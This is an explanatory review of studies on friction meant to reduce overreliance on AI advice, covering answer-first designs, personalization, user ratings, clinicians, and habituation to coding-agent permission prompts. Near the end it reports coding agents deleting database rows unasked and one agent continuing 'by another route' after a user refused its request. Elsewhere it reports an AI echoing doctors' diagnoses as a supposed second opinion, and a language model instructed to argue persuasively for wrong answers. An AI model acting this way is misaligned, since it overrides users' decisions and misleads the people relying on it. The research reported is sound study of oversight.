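People who favor friction can reply to the 2.2-hour figure that a sensible designer wouldn't delay every answer. The software could add a wait only when the AI's confidence is low, when a mistake would have serious consequences, or when the user tends to accept wrong answers.

Choosing which answers to delay based on the AI's confidence could save a lot of time. For example, a well-calibrated AI might give 900 answers with 99% confidence and 100 with 89% confidence. Of these, 9 in the first group and 11 in the second would be wrong, for an overall error rate of 2%. The next table applies the same 30-second wait and 19-point rise in detection to this example.

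| Answers with a wait | Total waiting | Extra errors caught | Waiting per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 8.3 hours | 3.8 | 2.2 hours |
| 100 at random | 50 minutes | 0.4 | 2.2 hours |
| The 100 least confident | 50 minutes | 2.1 | 24 minutes |
| The 900 most confident | 7.5 hours | 1.7 | 4.4 hours |

Using the wait only on the least confident answers, rather than on all of them, takes less than a fifth of the time per extra error caught, but misses almost half of the extra errors. The time saved per error comes entirely from the confidence figures, since choosing 100 answers at random doesn't reduce it.

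The stakes affect how much each caught error is worth, not how many errors turn up. Even a wait that adds up to 4.4 hours per caught error could make sense if the error would otherwise kill someone.

### Choosing by the person

Swaroop and colleagues found that people who accepted a lot of bad advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. This makes it possible to slow down only the people who need it. Some participants received a random mix of no advice, immediate advice and advice after a first answer. With the timers running, the half of this group who overrelied more scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice at once and 70% when they answered first. On easy puzzles, answering first only made them slower. The other half did about as well on hard puzzles either way, and were quicker when they saw the advice at once.

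These results came from an exploratory analysis with only about 23 people in each half. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tested the idea directly with similar puzzles. They identified overreliers with "probe questions", on which the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. Using responses to just two easy probes, they could sort people into heavier and lighter overreliers with 92% accuracy, and adding personality traits or response times didn't improve the accuracy.

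The researchers then used data from the earlier study to work out what each group should see. Heavier overreliers saw the AI's advice at once when the AI was certain and no advice when it was uncertain. Lighter overreliers saw the advice at once, except on easy puzzles when the AI was certain, where they had to answer first.

In the first experiment, with 147 people, the software switched to one of three policies halfway through. The table shows the results for participants who overrelied on the AI more.

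| Policy for heavier overreliers | Accuracy compared with the AI alone | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 4 points higher | 27.3 s |
| The policy meant for the other group | 2 points higher | 35.8 s |
| Advice always at once | 3 points lower | 25.8 s |

Personalizing the advice raised their accuracy by 7 points for an extra 1.5 seconds per puzzle, far less than the 14 seconds for answering first. The gain fell just short of significance (p = .07), and the policy meant for the other group did almost as well on accuracy. In a second experiment, which personalized the advice as soon as people had answered two probes, heavier overreliers were more accurate with their own policy than with the alternatives. Lighter overreliers did about equally well with every policy.

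Probes also take time and effort. People took about 6 minutes on average to reach the end of the second probe. In a hospital, someone would have to write cases with known answers and make sure the deliberate errors never reached a patient's record.

Another option is to ask users how much they trust the AI, as Srinivasan and Thomason did to decide when to add their 10-second pause. Doctors with low trust already rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when these differed from their own, compared with 40% for other doctors, so a pause meant to make them more skeptical would waste time at best. But the method needs a new rating after every case, and the participants had just learned whether the AI was right. People at work often don't find that out for weeks. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from behavior, but their estimates weren't accurate enough.

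### Learning when to help

A system can also learn which kind of help to give. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes training it on records of how earlier users responded. Offline reinforcement learning uses these records to look for the kind of help that led to the best results in each type of situation, without trying risky choices on new users. The designer decides what counts as a good result, such as accurate decisions or learning about the task.

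Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes two experiments by Buçinca and colleagues that used this method, with 316 and 964 participants. People chose exercises for fictional patients. The system could show a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer, depending on each person's skill and need for cognition and on the AI's confidence. In both experiments, people were significantly more accurate with the version trained for accuracy than with an AI that always showed its answer and an explanation. In many cases, they also did better than either people or the AI alone. The school doesn't report times, so it is unclear whether people worked more slowly to achieve this accuracy. A designer could include time in the training goal, for example by subtracting a small penalty for every second.

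*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Modiste, a tool that tries different forms of support while a person uses it and increasingly picks those that work best for that person. Srinivasan and Thomason object that this assumes people will keep responding to each form of support in the same way, even though their experience with it changes how much they trust it. The 2025 puzzle study supports the objection, because how people used the AI's advice seemed to depend on what kind of help they had seen earlier.

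### Errors the AI is sure about

Any system that uses confidence to choose which answers to check will miss errors made with high confidence. In the example with 1,000 answers, 9 of the 20 errors have 99% confidence, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated. Real models are often overconfident, which can make the problem worse.

The 2025 puzzle study avoided this problem because Swaroop and colleagues set the AI to be uncertain whenever its answer was wrong and certain whenever it was right or merely inferior. The rule for heavier overreliers, "no advice when the AI is uncertain", therefore hid every wrong answer. As with the blue maze route, software that can identify wrong answers this reliably could simply discard them. With real confidence figures, the rule would hide some right answers and show some wrong ones, so the gain would probably be smaller.

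Selective friction may also make people less careful with the answers shown without it. In the 2023 puzzle study, people without timers copied bad advice significantly more often when they saw immediate advice on only some puzzles than when they saw it on all of them. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect. It did not appear under time pressure, when overreliance was already high. The software chose those puzzles at random, so people could not tell from the immediate advice which answers were safe. If an interface delayed only the answers the AI was unsure of, users might trust every answer that came without a delay, as some programmers trusted code without highlights.

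A designer could also add the wait to a few confident answers, so that users could infer less from its absence. In the example, this would take 4.4 hours per extra error caught. It makes more sense to choose which answers to delay by their stakes, because the harm from a wrong dose doesn't depend on how sure the AI was. Swaroop and colleagues say accuracy matters more than usual when, for example, a patient has a life-threatening condition, but they did not test a system that chose on that basis.

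## Are the most effective interventions the least liked?

People may soon turn off an intervention that annoys them. The evidence is mixed on whether the designs that stop the most errors are also the ones people like least. Researchers and journalists often describe such a dilemma, based largely on the meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues write in their abstract that people gave the "least favorable subjective ratings" to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* likewise reports that participants disliked the interventions. But the experiment's ratings are less clear-cut than these summaries, and some other experiments suggest the opposite.

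### The ratings behind the claim

Participants in the meal experiment rated each design they had used on a scale from 1 to 5. For preference, they rated their agreement with the statement "I would like to use this system frequently."

| Average rating (1 to 5) | No AI | Explained AI | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use it frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
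| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing and explained AI differed significantly only in their complexity ratings. The gap in preference was 0.16 points, but given the standard errors, the true gap could be about 0.4 points or zero. People didn't find the task any harder with forcing, and they liked forcing significantly more than working without AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another on any rating.

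Buçinca and colleagues based their claim mainly on correlations. When the AI was wrong, lower ratings for preference and trust were correlated with better performance. They interpreted this as a trade-off between designs, but the same correlation can appear when the designs don't differ.

Suppose Ben and Carla, the invented reviewers from earlier, both try two interfaces. With either one, Ben catches 18 of the AI's 20 errors and Carla catches 3. Ben is hard to please and gives both interfaces a 3, while Carla gives both a 4. Ratings and errors caught are then perfectly negatively correlated across the two reviewers, even though the interfaces have the same average rating and the same results.

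Something like this probably happened in the meal experiment, because lower preference was also associated with finding the right ingredient more often when the AI was right. Judging by the published averages, people did slightly better on those questions with explained AI, which also had the higher preference rating, so a trade-off between designs would have produced the opposite correlation. More likely, some people were both better at the task and harder to please. Participants with a high need for cognition were much better at it, and their average preference rating for the AI designs was 3.56, compared with 3.80 for the others, though that difference was not significant.

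If Buçinca and colleagues included people who worked without AI in the correlation, those people may have strengthened it, because they did best on the questions where the AI was wrong and gave the lowest preference ratings. Their effect on the correlation would show only that people like having an AI, not that they dislike being made to think before using it.

### Who disliked forcing

The evidence of dislike is better among people with a high need for cognition. Their preference rating fell from 3.75 with explained AI to 3.44 with forcing, and their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56. Both drops were significant. Among people with a low need for cognition, preference rose slightly, from 3.73 to 3.86, and trust stayed at 3.93. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the difference between the two groups' changes in preference is right at the usual threshold for significance.

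The people who most enjoy thinking were the ones who disliked being made to think, which seems odd because they gained at least as much from it as the others did. They may have found the extra step unnecessary because they would have thought about the question anyway. Or the extra step may have helped them notice the AI's mistakes, which made them like the AI less. The drop in trust fits the second explanation, but the experiment can't separate the two.

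Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people with a low need for cognition might benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it. The benefit is uncertain, because forcing failed particularly among these people in the psychiatry study that Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarize.

### Liking compared with results

Bo and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 whether the advice made them more confident, seemed accurate and was helpful. Plain advice, with no intervention added, got the highest average rating on all three. This supports part of the claim, since participants rated the advice lower on average when it came with an intervention.

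But Bo and colleagues conclude that the least popular intervention, highlighting, had the least effect on reliance. It was the only one rated significantly lower than plain advice on all three scales. The disclaimer was the only intervention to improve the appropriate reliance ratio, and it didn't significantly lower people's ratings of accuracy or confidence.

The programming experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues goes against the claim more directly. Programmers rated how helpful and distracting the highlights were and whether they would pay for them. The edit-model highlights averaged 3.92 out of 7 and the generation-probability highlights 2.93, a significant difference. Programmers preferred the edit-model highlights, which helped them finish sooner, but rated even these about neutral. One participant complained that the generation-probability highlights were on "stuff that it had gotten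 right".

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts. Before their final judgment, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a key step failed, and some about both. A fourth group got no such questions. People rated the combination as significantly more helpful than either kind of question alone, but it didn't significantly reduce overreliance.

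Helpfulness ratings for the what-if questions and the assumption questions did not differ significantly, although Ghosh and colleagues also write in their abstract that people found the what-if questions more helpful. They consider the assumption questions more effective, but this isn't certain either. The assumption questions had the lowest overreliance in the raw figures, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, these questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions.

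The table also includes the maze experiments and Chen and Gero's study of chatbot friction, which measured how well people remembered their own writing instead of how many errors they caught.

| Study | What worked best | What people liked best | Same design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, designs with AI | Forcing, when the AI was wrong | Explained AI, but not significantly | Unclear |
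| Bo and colleagues, LSAT questions | Disclaimer | Plain advice | No |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, code | Edit-model highlights | Edit-model highlights | Yes |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, mazes | Highlighted route | Highlighted route, judged by the pay people gave up for it | Yes |
| Ghosh and colleagues, plans | Assumption questions in the raw figures, but not after adjustment | Both kinds of question together | Probably not |
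| Chen and Gero, six kinds of chatbot friction | Elenchus, for recall | User Echo, judged by frustration; Elenchus, judged by sense of ownership | Depends on the rating |

The two clear matches, the edit-model highlights and the marked maze routes, both made the work easier, whereas most of the other interventions added to it. People may therefore dislike the added work rather than the protection against errors. Six studies with different measures can't establish this, but it would explain why some effective designs are popular.

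### Effort people resent and effort they accept

Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analyzed more than 100 studies and found that most people avoid mental effort when they can, across a wide range of tasks and participants, according to Communications of the ACM. This fits the cost-benefit explanation Vasconcelos and colleagues gave for overreliance in the maze tasks.

Users can feel that an intervention isn't worth the delay even when it works. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the interface pauses on every answer, 49 out of 50 pauses delay a correct answer. The user notices every delay but sees the benefit only when she catches a mistake.

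Chen and Gero found that people's tolerance for the effort depended on its purpose. All six kinds of friction made people more frustrated than an ordinary chatbot did, but Think Multiplier and Timer Lockout raised frustration more than three times as much as User Echo. One participant objected that Think Multiplier made them "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". Timer Lockout hid replies before people had finished reading them, and another participant called revealing them again "a waste of time".

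Participants were more positive about effort that went into their own argument. They rated their sense of ownership over the text at 2.00 out of 5 with the ordinary chatbot, 4.25 with Elenchus (which replied only with questions) and 4.71 when writing without AI. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a study of 287 people, also found that people preferred AI partners that let them contribute meaningfully and deferred to them.

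These results suggest that people more readily accept being asked for their own judgment than being made to wait, though ratings in the meal experiment did not differ significantly between the two.

Whether users welcome a step or find it irritating can also depend on the task and how far along they are. One of Chen and Gero's participants had already settled on an argument and wanted facts to support it, so Elenchus's questions got in the way. Another thought such questions would be useful for studying but wanted them to be optional for writing.

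### Why ratings can mislead designers

Some ratings fall because an intervention works. People who noticed the AI's mistakes in the meal experiment had good reason to trust it less. Higher trust was also associated with more overreliance when participants picked the ingredient to replace. Lower trust is therefore part of the intended effect of forcing, rather than a drawback.

Other ratings reflect things the interface didn't change. For each exercise in the programming experiment, people received the same code whichever highlights they saw. Yet they seem to have ranked the three tools mainly by the quality of the code in the exercise they happened to do with each one. One participant ranked the edit-model tool last and the generation-probability tool first because the latter "gave me Python code that worked". Four participants found the edit-model highlights more useful but still ranked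 the generation-probability tool higher.

Thirteen of the 30 programmers ranked the edit-model tool first, nine chose the tool without highlights and eight chose the generation-probability tool, but the differences in average rank were not significant. Their answers about the highlights themselves showed a much clearer difference. Ratings of mental workload depended on whether people finished in time, averaging 35.6 out of 100 when they did and 53.4 when they didn't. Designers will therefore learn more by asking users about a particular feature than about the whole tool.

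People can also misjudge what helps them. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which students preferred passive lessons and thought they learned more from them, but actually learned more from active ones. Professional translators corrected more planted errors with highlights, though most thought the highlights hadn't helped them find anything extra. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, frequent users of language models rated the AI's advice higher but didn't rely on it any differently.

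Low ratings are still worth investigating. The programmers who complained about highlights on correct code had identified the main fault of using generation probability to choose what to highlight. But a company that chose the highest-rated version in Bo and colleagues' experiment would have picked plain advice and lost whatever benefit the disclaimer had.

### Whether people stop using what they dislike

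Buçinca and colleagues expect systems with forcing to attract fewer users because people will resist them. This is a prediction, since the researchers assigned the designs and participants couldn't switch. In Communications of the ACM, Giuseppe Riva, a psychology professor at the Catholic University of Milan, goes further and says people in consumer and routine use "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands", but he gives no figures to support this. He also thinks professionals in fields such as health care and law may be more willing to accept friction.

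*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) found that people who used an AI's help more often rated it as more competent and helpful. Using the AI may have improved their opinion of it, or a good opinion may have led them to use it more. But help had a cost in that experiment, and people seem to have kept asking for it even when this raised their overall costs. Greater use is not always a sign of a better design.

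In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people had access to an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it drew. The more errors they saw, the less they used it. The experiment didn't test friction, but it suggests that an intervention could reduce use just by making the AI's errors easier to notice. Using an AI less may be sensible when half of its diagrams contain errors.

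In studies that mostly covered single tasks, people responded to friction by using the AI's help less or avoiding the extra work. They followed good estimates less often when they had to finish the jar calculation themselves, and were slightly less likely to ask a follow-up question after a long wait on the French chatbot site. They also padded their requests to meet Think Multiplier's word minimum. One of Chen and Gero's participants said of Timer Lockout, "I just wrote it myself." None of the studies measured how many people would switch off an intervention over weeks of ordinary work.

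Some people seem willing to choose friction. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had reviewed plans with assumption questions, with what-if questions and with neither. Ten wanted at least one kind of question in their everyday AI tools. They may have been polite because a researcher was watching them work, and saying yes in an interview is easier than answering the questions every day. Chen and Gero point to ChatGPT's Study Mode, introduced in July 2025, as a sign of demand for friction that people can turn on themselves. It guides users through a problem step by step instead of just giving the answer. However, when protection is optional, the people who accept the most errors may be the least likely to turn it on.

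The harm from abandonment also depends on what people do instead. When the advice in the meal experiment was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. If half of the users switched forcing off and it worked equally well for the rest, the average would be about 17.5%, still more than double the rate without it. People who stopped using the AI would do better on those questions, at 49%, but their success across all questions would fall from 57% to 42%. Error propagation would be worst if forcing drove people to a different AI tool with no protection, because their success rate when the advice was wrong would return to 8%.

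## Do the results hold for professionals, long outputs and repeated use?

Most of the experiments described so far paid online workers to answer a few short questions in a single sitting. They had no patient or employer to answer to, and they never saw the interface again. A radiologist or programmer may use the same tool for years, on work she has trained to do, and the output she reviews may be long. Her expertise should help her notice mistakes, but she also has settled habits and a queue of cases, and she may have seen every warning in the tool hundreds of times.

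Little research covers professionals who repeatedly use AI for long outputs. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed how people deal with false information from AI tools that organizations provide, such as customer service chatbots, and found that direct studies in real settings remain rare. Nearly every study they reviewed measured whether people relied on the AI's answers, but few measured whether people doubted or tried to check them. So when an intervention works in a laboratory, it is often unclear which of these steps it changed, which makes it harder to predict whether it would work elsewhere.

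### Experts in their own field

The veterinary study is one of the few to test the timing of AI advice on specialists doing their usual job. Like the online workers in the meal experiment, radiologists who answered first followed the AI's mistakes less often. But Fogliato and colleagues also found that when these radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion than those who had seen its output from the start. They seem to have found it easier to dismiss the AI once they had committed to an answer, whereas designers hope that answering first will prompt people to look again when they disagree with it.

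Seeing the AI's output from the start also had very little influence on findings that were critical or life-threatening for the dog. Having the specialists answer first could therefore do little to reduce the AI's influence in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. The specialists may already have been looking carefully for those problems, regardless of the AI's output.

A trial with doctors found no clear advantage to having either the doctor or the AI analyze a case first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour, with help from a custom version of GPT-4. After the doctor and the AI had each analyzed a case, the system showed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticized each proposed diagnosis. The AI gave its analysis first for 27 of the doctors,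 and the other 43 had to give theirs first.

Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% for doctors using only conventional resources. The 3-point gap between the two orders was not significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 10-point gap. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test closest to patient care, doctors scored significantly higher when the AI went first, by about 9 points.

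This trial is weaker evidence against answering first than it may seem, because the AI alone scored 87% and the researchers didn't plant errors in its output. Anything that made doctors follow the AI more would therefore tend to raise their scores. The trial shows how doctors can benefit most from an accurate AI, but not how they can catch its mistakes. Among doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis improved the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases and lowered it in 12, where the AI may have led the doctor away from a better answer.

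The trial also revealed a problem that can't arise in experiments with prewritten advice. When doctors typed their own diagnoses into the system first, the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, tended to match them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. Everett and colleagues think the AI was anchoring on the doctor's input. A doctor who makes a mistake could then receive what looks like a second opinion supporting it. Designers can avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

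How the system presented its advice may have mattered more than the order. In an earlier trial with the same cases, access to an ordinary chatbot did not significantly improve doctors' scores, although the chatbot did very well by itself. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to their system's comparison of the two analyses. Doctors without AI scored about the same in both trials, which makes this explanation more plausible, but the trials had different participants, and doctors were not randomly assigned to one system or the other.

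Another experiment with specialists suggests that leaving out the AI's conclusion, which helped online fact-checkers, may not suit every profession. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested two displays on 35 experts in emergency care for injured children. Their diagnoses were significantly more accurate when they saw an AI summary of the patient's information with a recommendation than when they had no AI. The summary alone made no significant difference to accuracy, and neither display changed how long the experts took. People treating an injured child may not have time to draw a conclusion from a summary, whereas a fact-checker can spend several minutes on a quotation. However, the average gain in accuracy does not show how well the experts resisted wrong recommendations.

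Specialists don't always defer to an AI that goes first. In some breast-screening programs, a second radiologist reviews the first one's reading of each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared first readings by five radiologists with those by a commercial AI. Second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first reading when it came from the AI, though the AI's mistakes may just have been easier to spot. The AI also made mistakes more often, and final decisions were less accurate when it read first.

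Only the experiment on mental health emergencies directly compared professionals with other people. Clinicians and non-experts responded to a biased AI in much the same way. This suggests that results from online workers may apply to professionals, at least for decisions where extra training doesn't make the AI's bias easier to see.

Work pressure may change the size of these effects. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure didn't make pathology experts more likely to abandon correct estimates after wrong advice, but the resulting errors were larger. They didn't vary the interface, so the study doesn't show which design would most help experts who are short of time.

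### Reviewing a plan and a draft

A report takes longer to check than a single diagnosis, which a reviewer can compare with her own in seconds. A mistake in the AI's approach may also affect every paragraph of a report without making any one sentence look wrong. Some AI tools therefore list their planned steps, which gives users a shorter text to check.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan helped people find such mistakes. Each participant reviewed AI output for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a city council meeting. GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft for each task. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. The researchers made sure that each draft followed its plan, so the error carried over into the draft. The longest source document had 971 words, and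 the longest draft had 651.

Participants read the plan and draft, then rated how ready the two were for use. Next, some got assumption questions, some got what-if questions, some got both and some got neither. For the assumption questions, they picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. For the what-if questions, they chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. Everyone then rated the output again and wrote feedback for the AI.

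The assumption group had the lowest overreliance of the four groups, and according to the abstract, assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance". But the difference was significant only against the what-if group, which had the highest overreliance, and not against the group that had no questions. Some of that difference may therefore have come from what-if questions distracting people from the errors, rather than from assumption questions helping people find them.

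A second analysis makes the claim harder to accept because it ranks the groups in the reverse order. The researchers modeled feedback accuracy statistically, counting both missed errors and false alarms, and adjusted for the task and for differences between participants.

| Questions about the plan | Rank by raw feedback accuracy | Feedback accuracy in the adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% |
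| Both | 2nd | 42% |
| None | 3rd | 52% |
| What-if | 4th | 58% |

In the adjusted model, the odds of accurate feedback were significantly lower with assumption questions than with no questions (odds ratio 0.45). If that is right, the questions the abstract recommends made people worse at judging the AI's work.

A perfect reversal is suspicious, though, and could be the result of a labeling mistake, with the model predicting inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. Other evidence fits this explanation. In the raw data, people were less accurate on tasks with planted errors, but the model shows them as more accurate. The paper also describes the adjusted results as consistent with the raw ones, and at one point interprets the assumption group's low figure as fewer mistakes.

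If the labels are swapped, the adjusted model would support assumption questions, even compared with no questions. But the paper reports two very different results for that comparison, p = .002 in one test and p = .33 in another that corrects for multiple comparisons. Until the researchers resolve this, the experiment doesn't establish that either kind of question reduces overreliance compared with letting people review the output on their own.

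Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such questions might help. Seven of them didn't open the source document until the AI had produced its plan and draft. Questions about the plan often led people to return to the source, including some who had barely looked at it. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking, but when asked about assumptions, noticed that the AI had relied on information that wasn't in the source. The questions may help by getting people to look at the source again, which a designer could also encourage by showing it beside the draft.

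The experiment still doesn't test the hardest cases. Its 500-word drafts are much longer than answers to law school admission questions, but a coding agent can produce thousands of lines. Participants also gave feedback on the draft without correcting it themselves, and good feedback doesn't guarantee a good final document.

### When the same prompt appears every day

People pay less and less attention to something that keeps appearing without consequences, which psychologists call habituation. Someone who notices a warning at first may soon stop noticing it, especially if nothing bad happened when she ignored it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research showing that this happens with computer security warnings, and that people who see a request for permission don't necessarily understand it.

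Most experiments on AI advice are too short to detect habituation. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer seemed to help people, but they saw it only four times. In a study reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Familiarity could explain the difference, although the tasks and wording also differed. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, and that telling people where a particular AI tends to fail looks more promising.

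Coding agents provide far more evidence about repetition. Many ask for permission before they run a command, install software or open certain files. These prompts matter because an action may do damage that never shows up in the finished code, such as deleting a database. Like a cognitive forcing function, they stop work until the user decides, but they don't make her think before she clicks.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. The later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. Finding out whether users were reading the prompts required planting a dangerous one.

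In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen at least 50 prompts.

The drop is consistent with habituation, but testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 of them, which could explain some of it. Habituation can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so some may have assumed that nothing they approved could do real harm.

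Some prompts are also very hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found 31 in which an uninformative prompt contributed to the problem. It notes that approval prompts typically show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. In the terms of the maze experiments, such a prompt takes too much effort to check. A prompt that listed the files the command would delete would be much easier to check.

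Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, one participant described refusing several requests, only for the agent to continue by another route. The participant couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. The study also suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If so, asking users whether they trust the agent would not reveal the problem.

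Claude Code users seem to review plans more critically than individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes and 3% of the permission requests. Plans appear less often, describe the work in ordinary language and give people more to disagree with. The difference shows that people who click through one kind of prompt can still engage with another kind in the same tool. However, users presumably reject many plans because their preferences changed, not because they caught an error, so the rejection rates don't measure how well each kind of review stops mistakes.

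The company's figures also give some idea of how many people turn off an unpopular safeguard, a question that the experiments on popularity left open. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble.

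### Learning from an AI's record

Repeated use could also help people by giving them time to learn how reliable a tool is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with an advisor and answered those again. In the conversations covered here, the advisor was a language model that the researchers told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could.

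Over the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many switched to the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and feedback | AI right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
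|---|---|---|---|
| First: told the correct answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second: not told | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third: told the correct answers | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third: not told | 38% | – | 48% |

Without feedback, people followed an AI that had been wrong four times in a row about as readily as one that had been right four times. The difference in the third experiment, 38% versus 48%, was not significant. With feedback, they followed the unreliable AI much less. The third experiment gives the strongest evidence because it randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times.

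The rates are lower in the third experiment because the researchers made it harder to change people's minds. In the first two, the last question was one the participant had been least confident about, and people guessing again would have switched about 40% of the time. In the third, the last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

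In the third experiment, when the AI had been right four times and people knew it, 67% gave up a correct answer that they had been confident about, compared with 38% of people who hadn't learned the correct answers. Although feedback protected people from a bad AI, it seems to have made them more likely to accept an occasional mistake from a good one.

The same could easily happen at work. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, a user's first five answers have about a 90% chance of all being right (0.98⁵). She would reasonably learn from accurate feedback to trust the AI, but the feedback wouldn't help her recognize the one wrong answer in 50. Park and colleagues' slow algorithm raised the same problem.

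People noticed some signs of error even without feedback. In the early conversations of the third experiment, the AI persuaded those who got no feedback 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. But they didn't carry their doubts over to the next question. In the second experiment, people rated the AI that was always wrong as mistaken more often than the one that was always right, yet they followed both equally often. An interface could use these doubts by keeping a visible record of when the user disagreed with the AI and what turned out to be true.

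These experiments involved only five short conversations, and nearly all the evidence on the always-wrong AI comes from psychology students. Few real systems are always wrong or instructed to argue for false answers. Jones and colleagues point out that prompt feedback may also be rare outside the laboratory. Programmers get some from failed tests, but a doctor may never learn what happened to a patient she saw once. In such jobs, an employer would have to provide the feedback, for instance by occasionally including cases with known answers, like the probe questions Swaroop and colleagues used to identify overreliers.

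### Error rates from products in use

No company appears to have published a randomized trial that tested a confidence display, an answer-first step or highlighting in a working product and counted the AI errors in people's finished work. Meta's randomized trial of AI-written fixes measured how long code reviews took. Meta also tested scores that compare an agent's code with the developer's request, but it didn't randomize that test.

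Of the 290 accident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 105 involved a failure of user review, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Some of these users had accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. But the reports don't include sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how often accidents happen or how much more dangerous it is to turn the prompts off.

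Anthropic's data on Claude Code come closest to a field test. In August 2026, Claude Code's auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans. It replaces most permission prompts with a separate AI check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Auto mode is a form of selective friction in which the AI check determines when a person is involved.

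In the test with 1,053 planted commands, auto mode blocked 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had let through, so having both review every command would have caught 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a working database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in ordinary use. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more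 code changes.

Even if the figures are accurate, auto mode takes most of the reviewing away from people rather than making them better at it. An earlier version missed 17% of the harmful actions in a set of 52 real cases, and Anthropic acknowledged that someone who checked every action carefully might be worse off with auto mode. The planted-command test suggests that few people check that carefully after 50 prompts.

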